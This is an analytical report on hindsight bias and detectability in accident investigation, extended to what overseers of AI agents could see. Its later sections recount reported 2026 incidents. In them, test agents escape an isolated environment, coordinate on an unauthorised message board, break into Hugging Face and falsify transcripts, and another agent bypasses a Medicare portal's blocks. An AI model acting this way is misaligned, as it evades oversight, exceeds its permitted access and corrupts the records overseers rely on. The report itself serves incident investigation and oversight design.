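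In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the idea of optimal sampling to criticise the concept of complacency. An operator with several things to watch must leave each unwatched some of the time, so even an optimal monitor will miss some signals. A missed signal therefore shows complacency only if the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. In many laboratory studies, researchers had instead counted a missed or late detection as complacency in itself. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

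The dial experiment gives some support to the point about design. When the fastest dial was in the middle of the top row, the students looked at it 0.55 times a second. They looked at it 0.43 times a second when it was in a corner, in the layout that demanded the most eye movement. The same students used both layouts, so the layout probably explains the difference.

To see how an optimal monitor can miss things, suppose that the valve sticks once in every 1,000 hours and shows amber for 20 seconds, with p again at 0.5. Each look at screen three takes attention from other work, which counts as a cost of 1, and a missed failure costs L. If the operator looks r times an hour, and D is also in hours, her expected cost is:

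cost per hour = r + (L/1,000) × exp(−rpD)

If L is a million, the cost is lowest when she looks about six times a minute, and at that rate she still misses the signal 36% of the time. If L is 100,000, looking costs more than it saves, so the best policy is never to check for the light.

This sensitivity to L is a serious objection to judging people by an optimal rate, because in a real plant nobody knows L to within a factor of ten. If the failure has never happened before, its frequency is a guess too. Even in a laboratory, the optimum depends on the model. In the valve example, the best rate rises with the frequency of failures. But *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimum for a simulated flight with one automated task, and found that it should be the same however reliable the automation was. Participants with constant,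 highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by this standard, but they became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this does not fit complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

Investigators can partly get around the difficulty by calculating the optimal rate of looking for the lowest and highest plausible costs, then checking whether the operator looked less often than even the lowest rate. The Tempe operator once looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which no plausible estimate would justify in someone whose job was to watch the road. The range for the valve runs from no looks at all to six a minute, so the charge of complacency fails. This test leaves many cases undecided, but that seems acceptable for an accusation, because nobody can show that an operator looked too rarely without saying how often a good one would have looked.

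### Asking peers and testing them

Investigators can't work out from one accident how likely people would be to notice the failure. As Douer and Meyer explain, a single event gives only one value for each variable, which is not enough to infer the underlying distribution. Investigators also need data from other people, or a model of them.

The older method is the substitution test, in which investigators ask whether a comparable peer would have acted differently in the same situation. Neil Johnston proposed it in the 1990s, and the psychologist James Reason made it widely known. It is quick, and peers know which rules people follow in practice. But they usually know how the case ended, and Fischhoff's subjects could not ignore a known outcome even when they were guessing what other people would have said. Peers may also predict their own attention badly. In the gorilla experiment, 20 of the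 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, and it seems unlikely that as many would have predicted this beforehand. And if every peer skips the same check, the test shows that skipping it is normal but not whether it is safe.

Douer and Meyer use a calculation instead of a peer. They estimate the expected value of each option, given what the person knew, and score the chosen action as exp(value of the chosen action − value of the best action). An action worth 0.1 less than the best one scores 0.90, and an action worth 2 less scores 0.14. The score depends on the unit of value, which is a weakness. Measuring the same outcomes in a unit one tenth the size turns the difference of 0.1 into 1, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.37. The calculation also takes the person's information as given, so it can't show whether they should have noticed more.

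A replay test measures noticing directly. Investigators show comparable people the reconstructed situation without telling them the outcome, and count how many notice the problem before the deadline. In the valve case, operators from similar plants would sit at the same four screens and handle the same tank alarm, and the amber light would appear for 20 seconds at the same point. The test must include the alarm because someone who is only watching has more attention to spare than the operator did.

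Trained people can do worse in such conditions than an investigator might expect. UC Santa Barbara describes a study in which pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to monitor. When the researchers asked them at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the task up to half the time.

### Why a replay needs uneventful cases

If every replay contains a failure, participants can score perfectly by always reporting a problem. Investigators therefore need to include cases where nothing went wrong and count the false alarms. Suppose that 80% of participants report a problem in the valve case. If only 5% report one in the uneventful cases, their d′ is about 2.5, and they can clearly tell the difference. If 70% do, d′ is only about 0.3, and most of the apparent catches come from participants who report a problem whether or not there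 is one.

Uneventful cases also affect what participants expect. Grier and colleagues (2003) note that critical signals usually make up only 2% to 5% of events in laboratory studies of vigilance, and that the share in real work may be even lower. At 2%, each participant has to sit through 49 uneventful cases for every failure, which takes a lot of time, so investigators will be tempted to use a higher share. But people who expect a failure in every other case will probably look harder and intervene on weaker evidence than an operator on a quiet night, so their hit rate is likely to be too high. A low hit rate is therefore strong evidence that the failure was hard to detect, while a high one is much weaker evidence that the operator would have noticed it.

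### What ten people can show

Replay tests need trained people and a realistic set-up, so the groups will often be small. If none of ten participants notices the failure, the best single estimate is that no operator would, but the true proportion could be much higher. If a proportion q of comparable operators would notice, the chance that all ten participants miss the failure is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 26%. Statisticians call this value of q the one-sided 95% upper limit. If nobody notices, the limit is about 10% with 30 participants and first drops below 5% with 59.

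Zero out of ten is therefore enough to reject the claim that most operators would have noticed, but not to show that hardly any would. High counts are also uncertain in a sample this small. If eight out of ten notice, the 95% lower limit on the share of all operators who would notice is about 49%, so investigators can't quite rule out that fewer than half would. With nine out of ten, the limit is about 61%.

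These limits also hold only if the participants are independent and typical of comparable operators. Ten colleagues who learned the job from the same instructor may all miss the same things, and testing two people five times each does not give a sample of ten.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a large, careful replay shows that 70% of comparable operators would have noticed the valve in time. Whether that makes the failure detectable depends partly on what people will do with the answer. If the plant wants to dismiss the operator, 70% seems too low, because three in ten of her competent colleagues would also have missed it. For an engineer deciding whether the light is an adequate safeguard, even 95% may be too low, because operators in an industry with 1,000 such faults a year would miss about 50 of them.

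Extreme thresholds are easier to reject. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible, so requiring a 100% chance of noticing would excuse almost every operator. With a threshold near zero, almost every operator would be blamed, because somebody might notice nearly anything. Choosing a threshold between these requires a judgment that a replay test can't supply, about how bad it is to blame a careful person compared with excusing a careless one.

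Legal standards of proof set how sure a court must be of a claim, which is a different question from how likely operators must be to notice a failure. Douer and Meyer explain that a civil claim generally needs to be only more probable than not, while a criminal charge requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under either standard, a court could be quite sure that only 30% of operators would have noticed. The two kinds of threshold become similar when the claim is that an attentive operator would have caught the failure. The claimant may then recover everything if 55% of attentive operators would have caught it and nothing if 45% would have, although a replay with ten people could not distinguish these two rates. Douer and Meyer criticise this all-or-nothing rule for treating a slightly more probable alternative as certain.

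Investigators should choose their threshold before they run the replay. Once they know that seven out of ten people noticed the light, someone can blame the operator by setting the threshold at a majority, or clear her by setting it at nine out of ten.

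## How far does knowing the outcome distort a reconstruction?

Knowing what a signal meant can lead an investigator to misjudge how easy it was to notice, even if he has complete recordings of the displays, a good gaze record and clocks that agree to the second. Fischhoff's experiments showed this bias in people's estimates of how likely historical outcomes had been. Later researchers found it in judgments about pictures, which are closer to an investigator's work.

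### Blurred photographs

*Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments with photographs of celebrities that Harley, Carlsen and Loftus published in 2004. People watched a blurred face slowly sharpen and named it as early as they could. They then saw the clear photograph and had to pick either the level of blur at which they had recognised the face themselves or the level at which somebody else would. In both cases they chose pictures that were too blurred. Warning them about the bias did not reduce it.

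Wu and colleagues adapted the task to measure the bias in percentage points. They showed 97 students blurred photographs, half of which contained a person, and asked whether a person was there. Three groups of 20 other students then saw the same blurred photographs and estimated how many of the first students had said yes. One group had just seen each photograph unblurred, another had only read whether it contained a person, and the third had not been given the answer.

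If the same share of the first students thought they saw a person in two photographs, a good estimate of that share would be the same for both, whether or not a person was there. But estimates were higher when there was a person, by 35 points in the group that had seen the clear versions, 18 points in the group that had read the answer, and 8 points in the group given neither. So reading the answer distorted estimates, and seeing it produced a gap about twice as large. An investigator who has spent a week looking at a screenshot with the amber light circled in red is probably more like the students who saw the clear photographs.

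In another experiment, Wu and colleagues showed the estimators where the first students had looked. For photographs with a person in them, the bias fell by about half. But it also fell by about a fifth among estimators who weren't shown the gaze patterns, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. Accuracy did improve significantly more with the gaze patterns than without them. These results modestly support showing investigators the operator's gaze before they judge what she should have seen.

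The 35 points will not carry over to a control room, because the students had nothing else to do, they were looking for a person in every picture, and the bias varied greatly with how hard the picture was. The bias also does not always appear. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, although their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened.

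### The same mammograms, read twice

Radiologists have run something close to the experiment an accident investigator would want. After a breast cancer diagnosis, doctors can re-examine the patient's earlier mammogram, which was read as normal, and ask whether the tumour was already visible. Every reviewer sees the same image, so researchers can compare reviewers who know about the cancer with those who don't.

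In *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma* (Harvey, 1993), reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of 73 patients who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the diagnosis saw evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41%). Reviewers who also had the later mammogram showing the cancer saw evidence in the earlier mammograms of another 25. If they also agreed about the first 30, which seems likely, they considered the cancer visible in 75% of the patients.

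*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) compares several ways of reviewing 231 interval cancers, cancers that appear between two screening appointments. Six Norwegian radiologists judged whether the original reader had missed each one. Their blind reviews included 373 normal cases, so they could not assume that a given case had anything to find.

In a Stockholm study summarised by McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, even vague knowledge of the outcome made a difference. Reviewers read 59 screening films from women who later had interval cancers, mixed with 416 other films, nearly all normal. When they reviewed interval cancers with no other films mixed in, they identified nearly twice as many cancers. They apparently still did not know where each cancer was, because one unit chose the wrong area or the wrong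 breast almost as often as the right place.

| Review | What reviewers judged | Blind or mixed with normal films | With knowledge of the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, 73 patients | Evidence of cancer visible | 41% | 75% |
| Norway, 231 cancers | Original reader missed it | 20% alone, 23% in pairs | 36% alone, 34% by consensus |
| Stockholm, 59 cancers | Correct site identified | 12% to 15% | 25% to 27%, knowing only that every case was a cancer |

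Harvey's blind reviewers had found 30 of the 55 cancers that the informed reviewers could apparently see. An informed reading can establish that a signal "was there to be seen", but only a blind reading gives much evidence of whether a competent person would have noticed it. Even the blind figures may be too high, because cancers made up about one in six of the films in the mixed Stockholm review, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening.

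The signs that only Harvey's informed reviewers saw may well have been the faint beginnings of a tumour, and knowing where to look may have helped the reviewers find them. Most were asymmetric densities, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. Harvey concludes that overlooking such a sign is not necessarily negligent. Some of these densities may instead have been harmless tissue that looked suspicious because the reviewers knew the diagnosis. To separate the two, researchers would have to give reviewers a false diagnosis for some films, as Fischhoff gave some of his readers false endings.

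Courts face the same difficulty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

In a more recent trial, reported in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read the earlier examinations blind. In 53 of 110 cases, none of them marked anything suspicious, and those cases counted as true negatives. Only the other 57 went to an informed review. An accident team could adopt the same safeguard, so that nobody can later call a cue obvious if every blind reader passed over it.

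### Pausing, zooming and slow motion

A recording lets investigators examine a moment for longer than the operator could. If they watch the 20 seconds of amber light three times at quarter speed, they see it for four minutes. The pilots of Flight 447 had one chance to hear the 0.4-second burst of stall warning that anyone can now loop until it is unmistakable.

Zooming in on one reading removes the others that competed for the operator's attention. A close-up of the oxygen pressure on the Apollo 13 controller's screen would leave out the other 53 values that were changing. It would be accurate and might help establish what the reading was, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether he should have picked it out.

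Slow motion may also affect how people judge intent. Caruso, Burns and Converse (*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, 2016) showed 1,610 people surveillance footage of a murder or violent contact in professional American football. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the act was intentional. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that they also felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had passed. In four further experiments, seeing both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it, according to the abstract reproduced in Bownds's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016).

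These experiments measured perceived intent, so they do not show that slow motion makes people overrate how visible a warning was. Their result may not hold for trained viewers. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* reports no significant difference between speeds in how elite officials rated intent. However, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees chose more severe punishments after watching tackles in slow motion. The main argument against using slow motion to judge detectability is that it gives viewers extra time, which nobody disputes.

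The camera's position matters too. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, compared footage of the same incidents from an officer's body camera and a dashboard camera. Viewers of the body-camera footage thought the officer acted less intentionally, partly because they saw less of him. This too is a finding about intent. A single camera can also misrepresent what an operator could see. It may have a clear view of something that a pillar hid from her, or it may record less than she could see, as the Uber road camera seems to have done in Tempe.

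Investigators still need to pause and magnify recordings to put events in order. But anyone who will judge whether the failure was noticeable should first watch the whole scene once, at normal speed and from as near the operator's position as possible, and write down what they noticed. They can't do this properly after studying the close-ups.

### Would another team reach the same account?

Two teams with the same records may reconstruct an accident differently, and the difference is easy to miss if their totals are similar. In the mixed review, three Stockholm reviewers identified 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers, or about nine, nine and seven, but between them they picked out 13 different cancers. All the units, using both methods, agreed on only four. Two accident teams could likewise each report five missed cues and have only two in common.

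Teams should agree closely on the time of a data log entry. They have much more freedom in deciding where the story starts, which remarks belong together and what the operator believed. Dekker and the Colombian investigators used the same Cali transcript, but he thought they had created the theme of hurry themselves. In Tempe, the NTSB and the police relied on much of the same evidence but differed over how certain it was that an attentive operator would have prevented the crash. These examples show that analysts can disagree, but not how often, because the cases are not a random sample and Dekker was responding to the official report.

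To measure agreement, two teams would have to build timelines independently from the raw records and compare them entry by entry. They should compare the causes they name separately, because they could agree on every time and still disagree about why the operator acted as she did. Repeating a whole investigation would be expensive, but a second team could reconstruct just the few minutes that matter.

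Even if the teams agreed, hindsight could still have influenced them all. In Norway, informed radiologists classified 36% of the cancers as missed when they worked alone and 34% when they decided by consensus. Discussion hardly changed the figure, perhaps because everyone knew the diagnosis. Using outside reviewers may not help either. The Stockholm study found no evidence that reviewers from other screening units classified films differently from those reviewing their own unit's cases, although the insiders knew that outsiders were also taking part.

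### How often did the same cue mean nothing?

Accident investigators usually begin with a failure and search backwards for cues. This can show that a cue came before the failure, but not how often the same cue appears without a failure following. All 73 patients in Harvey's study had cancer, so it likewise cannot show how many healthy women have the same asymmetric densities.

The Stockholm reviewers also read 390 normal films, and wrongly picked out 3%, 8% and 11% of them. Each reviewer would therefore have recalled between 12 and 43 healthy women, compared with at most nine correctly identified cancers. A review of the cancers alone would have included the correct identifications but none of the false alarms.

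In the valve case, suppose the valve moves 30 times in each eight-hour shift and sticks once in 1,000 hours, so there are 3,750 normal movements for every failure. Suppose too that the data log shows a 20-second amber light in 90% of failures and 1% of normal movements. The light is 90 times as likely in a failure as in a normal movement, but the operator would still get about 42 harmless lights for every real warning, because 1% of 3,750 is 37.5 and 90% of one failure is 0.9. An investigator who looked only at failures would not see the harmless ones and would think the light an excellent warning.

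She may still have been wrong to ignore the light. If checking the valve takes ten seconds, checking it after every harmless light would take about six minutes in 1,000 hours, which is worth doing to save a reactor. If each check meant shutting the reactor down, ignoring the light could be reasonable. Investigators need to know how many harmless signals there were to tell which situation she was in. They can often find out from the same data log by searching a random sample of uneventful shifts for the same pattern. They should define the pattern before they search, or they may keep adding details from the accident until no other shift matches.

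### How to word the finding

A finding about detectability should keep the blind and informed results separate, and give the false alarms and the chosen standard beside them. For the valve, it might read:

The amber light was on for 20 seconds, according to the data log. Eight of ten engineers who knew about the fault called the light easy to see. Thirty operators handled the same tank alarm without knowing the outcome, and nine recognised the fault within ten minutes (30%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 49%). One of the 30 reported a fault in an uneventful case. The log also contains 38 similar signals from the previous 1,000 hours with no fault behind them. The team had set the standard for detectability at 80% before the test, so it does not consider the failure detectable.

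Investigators who have only informed judgments cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount for hindsight. The gap between informed and blind reviewers was about 34 points in Harvey's study but 10 to 16 points in the Norwegian one. The definition of a miss can matter even more. In the Norwegian study, the share of missed cancers was 36% under the most generous design, but 1.3% when the researchers counted only cancers that reviewers had rated at least "probably malignant".

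The 95% interval accounts only for chance variation in which 30 operators took part, not for errors in the reconstruction. If the team doesn't know whether the operator had dimmed her screen, for example, it should test both versions and report both results. If 85% notice the bright light and 40% the dim one, the team cannot tell whether the failure met the 80% standard. If the team cannot run a blind test, it can report that the light was on and that people who knew where to look could see it, but not that the operator should have noticed it.

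## Which records show what the overseer of an AI agent saw?

An AI agent usually leaves a fuller record than the Royal Majesty did. Agent software typically saves a trajectory, the sequence of the agent's actions and the results it received. This can include every command, every reply, and the text in which the model worked out what to do next. The software usually shows the overseer much less, perhaps a summary, a collapsed list of steps or the start of a long command, and she sees nothing if the agent runs unattended. Investigators who treat the trajectory as a record of what she saw could easily overestimate what she knew.

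Suppose an agent asks for permission to run a 210-character command. The first part deletes old test files, and the last 40 characters delete a folder of customer backups. The approval window shows the first 80 characters, followed by three dots and a "Show more" button. The overseer approves. A reviewer who reads the whole command in the trajectory may conclude that she knowingly agreed to delete the backups, but the window did not show her that part unless she pressed the button.

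The overseer may also have seen things that are missing from the trajectory. A colleague may have warned her in a chat message, or a security tool may have sent her an alert that the agent never received.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | What the model received and what it produced | Whether any of it reached a person |
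| Tool calls | What the agent asked a terminal, browser or database to do, and what came back | Whether the action took effect, and whether the overseer's screen showed it |
| System changes | Which files, records or accounts changed, and when | Whether anyone knew |
| Alerts | That software raised a warning, when, and for whom | Whether that person saw it, and how often the same warning had been false |
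| Rendered screens | What the display showed at the moment of capture | What it showed between captures, and where she looked |
| Approval prompts | What the software asked, which choices it offered, and when someone using her account answered | Whether she read the request |
| Scrolling and window focus | Whether hidden text came into view, and which window was receiving her typing | Whether she read the text. A window on a second monitor can be visible without having focus |
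| Interface version | How the software shortened and grouped information by default | Her own settings, unless the software saved them |
| Other work in progress | What else needed her attention, such as other agents, messages or calls | How she divided her attention |

If nobody saved the overseer's screen, investigators can sometimes re-create it, as the BEA did for some of Flight 447's displays. For an AI agent, they load the trajectory into the same version of the software, with the same window size and the same sections open. A later version might show 200 characters of a command where the earlier one showed 80. Companies can update web-based software for every customer at once, so the old version may no longer run anywhere unless the company kept a copy. If a language model wrote the summary on the overseer's screen, running the model again may produce different words, so the software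 needs to save the original summary.

How long an overseer took to answer limits how much she can have read. At four words a second, a 60-word approval window takes about 15 seconds to read, so an overseer who clicked after two seconds cannot have read it all. If she took five minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

### What two proposals for agent logs leave out

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. Each entry should carry a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component involved. Developers should also keep a history of changes to the system and, for each tool, a record of what the agent tried to do, what information came back, any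 errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use. In serious cases, investigators may need access to the same model version to rerun the incident.

They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data without any action by the user. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the inputs, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

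Even with detailed logs, it can be hard to establish what the agent itself saw. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs may come from the test, the software around the model and the company that provides the model, so reconstructing exactly what the agent saw "can be non-trivial". An investigator who has only one of these sources may be missing some of the agent's instructions.

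Kirgis and colleagues checked the instructions, database and expected answers in a test of airline customer-service agents and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the agents' average rate of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so many of the apparent failures had come from faulty tasks. A reviewer who doesn't know what the approval window displayed could similarly blame an overseer for overlooking information that the window never showed.

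Neither paper recommends preserving a record of what the overseer saw. Ezell and colleagues come closest by listing "results returned to users in chatbot interfaces" among the outputs to log. But a returned result may have been in a collapsed section or below the bottom of the window. They also suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic information, such as browser settings, which could help re-create a screen. They do not mention scrolling, approval prompts or the overseer's other work.

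The omission is understandable in the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, which is about benchmark tests, where there is often no overseer. It is odder in the earlier paper, by Ezell and colleagues, which takes its approach from human factors research and cites an aviation scheme with a category for unsafe supervision. They ask whether the agent failed to notice information, misunderstood it, made a poor decision or carried out an action badly. These questions are worth asking about the overseer too, but their framework has no category for the overseer.

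### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The cybersecurity test, called ExploitGym, ran with some safeguards switched off in an environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study the same day by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

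In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The study focuses on what the agents did and excludes OpenAI's own investigation process, so the company's report is the main source on what people knew.

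According to that report, on-call security staff investigated alerts from automated monitoring tools. OpenAI also had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly for internal coding and much less for research. The report does not identify anyone who watched the ExploitGym runs as they happened.

| Date (UTC) | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
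| Around 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission in an earlier training run | An internal team observes both. The report does not describe its response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity on the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared software service | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access. They take the service offline and add restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |
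| 8 to 13 July | Agents set up a new message board, then break into Hugging Face from 11 July | The report lists no alert and no response |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
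| 20 July | Credentials that the agents took match some that Hugging Face had already replaced | The two companies connect their investigations |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to link it to its own agents. It had received an alert about the same test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff saw the alert, investigated it and traced it to the right test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, but "missed" is the wrong word for this one. We still need to explain why staff thought the test could continue.

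Part of the explanation may be that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so responders would expect some alarming activity. To judge their advice, an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts had come from harmless tests, but the report does not give a number. The responders had also found that the agents were using a shared service to communicate with each other and reach other parts of the network. The test was not meant to measure this, so the advice is harder to defend.

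Information known to one group did not necessarily reach another. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet the responders had found a board on 27 June, and another team had seen similar activity in May. The leaders may have received a summary that omitted the board, or they may have been told about it without any sign that it mattered. The text of the alerts, the responders' notes and the messages to the leaders would help show what the leaders were told, but the report includes none of them. It also doesn't describe what any of these people had on their screens.

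OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Someone also has to act on an alert, and no one acted on the alert of 27 June. Under a new rule that addresses this problem more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This means acting on weaker evidence, so staff will presumably interrupt more harmless tests.

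#### How reliable was the agents' own record?

The METR team worked from the message-board data and about 1,300 trajectories, which they call transcripts. This was too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". Their data was missing some communication, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

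The dates of the transcripts limit what can be learned from them about the earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI set the study period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so they had little direct evidence of what the agents were doing around the time of the first alert.

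METR's team also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those monitors use a different copy of the record from the one METR read. Investigators would be safer comparing a trajectory with a record of system changes that the agent could not edit.

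Even an accurate record of the message board would show little about what a person could have noticed. The agents sent the 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, roughly ten a minute, which is too fast for anyone to read them all as they arrived. However, a handful of messages would have been enough for an overseer watching the board to see that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. To decide whether the failure was observable, investigators would need to know whether anyone's job included monitoring the board.

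### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

On 23 November 2026, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, arranges them as a timeline and puts the breach between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. The same magazine's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which was the date in California at the time.

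The timeline's June entry doesn't mention an alert at either organisation or anyone watching the agent. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The word "by" means someone may have found the breach earlier. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August.

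The size of the review helps explain why a saved record may go unnoticed. At one run a minute, without breaks, a person would need about 1,900 years to look at a billion runs. OpenAI had some record of the run, or it could not have found the breach in August. But without an alert or some other reason to open that record, its staff had no realistic chance of noticing the breach in June.

OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He admitted that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

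Much more is known about what people saw after OpenAI sent its warning. The email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found it during a daily check at 2:12 pm the next day, 35 and a half hours later, and nobody is known to have read it before then. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September.

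Those times show when particular people received the information, but similar evidence is missing for June. Services Australia had its own logs, which its staff reviewed in September to check OpenAI's account. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had refused the agent before it found a way around the blocks. If the logs included those refusals, the entries could have been a warning sign. But public websites routinely refuse automated requests, so an investigator would need to know how unusual these refusals looked among the rest. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

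### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, border control and critical infrastructure. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

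Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

None of these duties applies yet. Most would have started on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

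Even when the four Articles apply, complying with them will probably not produce a record of what the overseer's screen showed. A provider could comply with Article 14 by building a clear interface, without recording what it displayed on a given day. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the system generates, so they don't help if the system never logged the display. Under Article 12, a regulator could reasonably expect a provider to log approval prompts and the overseer's answers, because they seem relevant to checking how a system operates. But the Article does not mention them, and reading it as requiring screen images or a record of scrolling would be a stretch.

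Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could therefore find out who confirmed a match, but the Article does not require a record of how large the two faces appeared on the screen or whether the software showed a confidence score beside them.

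The high-risk duties would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it found the Medicare breach in a review of training and evaluation runs.

### Privacy and the surveillance of overseers

Agent logs already contain sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies redact the logs they include in incident reports and keep the complete logs for a default period, extending it if necessary for an investigation. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Some customers can arrange for a developer to store nothing. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising logs and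 restricting who can read them. Both papers discuss users' privacy and companies' secrets, but not the overseer's privacy.

A complete recording of an overseer's screen could capture passwords, private messages and other people's medical or financial details. If it also included every click and pause, managers could use it to measure how fast she works. Pilots' unions raised a similar objection to cockpit image recorders. Monitoring can also make the records less reliable. If managers check that overseers scroll to the bottom of every request, some will learn to scroll without reading, and the scrolling record will be less useful to an investigator.

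Companies can make recording less intrusive by capturing only the window in which the overseer supervises the agent. They can save the window's displayed text, size, scroll position and open sections without filming the rest of her desktop. That would be enough to re-create most approval requests. It would not show what else she was doing, but timestamps from other systems could show some of it. For example, a call log could show that she was on a call from 14:02 to 14:09 without recording what anyone said.

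It is harder to decide how long to keep the recording. A recorder that overwrites itself after a few hours would protect the overseer's privacy fairly well and would work for failures that people notice immediately, such as a deleted database. It would have been useless in the Medicare case, where OpenAI seems to have taken weeks to find the breach. A 30-day limit would also have been too short if OpenAI found the breach close to 12 August, but six months would have been ample. Companies could keep detailed records for longer only when an agent has access to something important, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for the agent's own logs.

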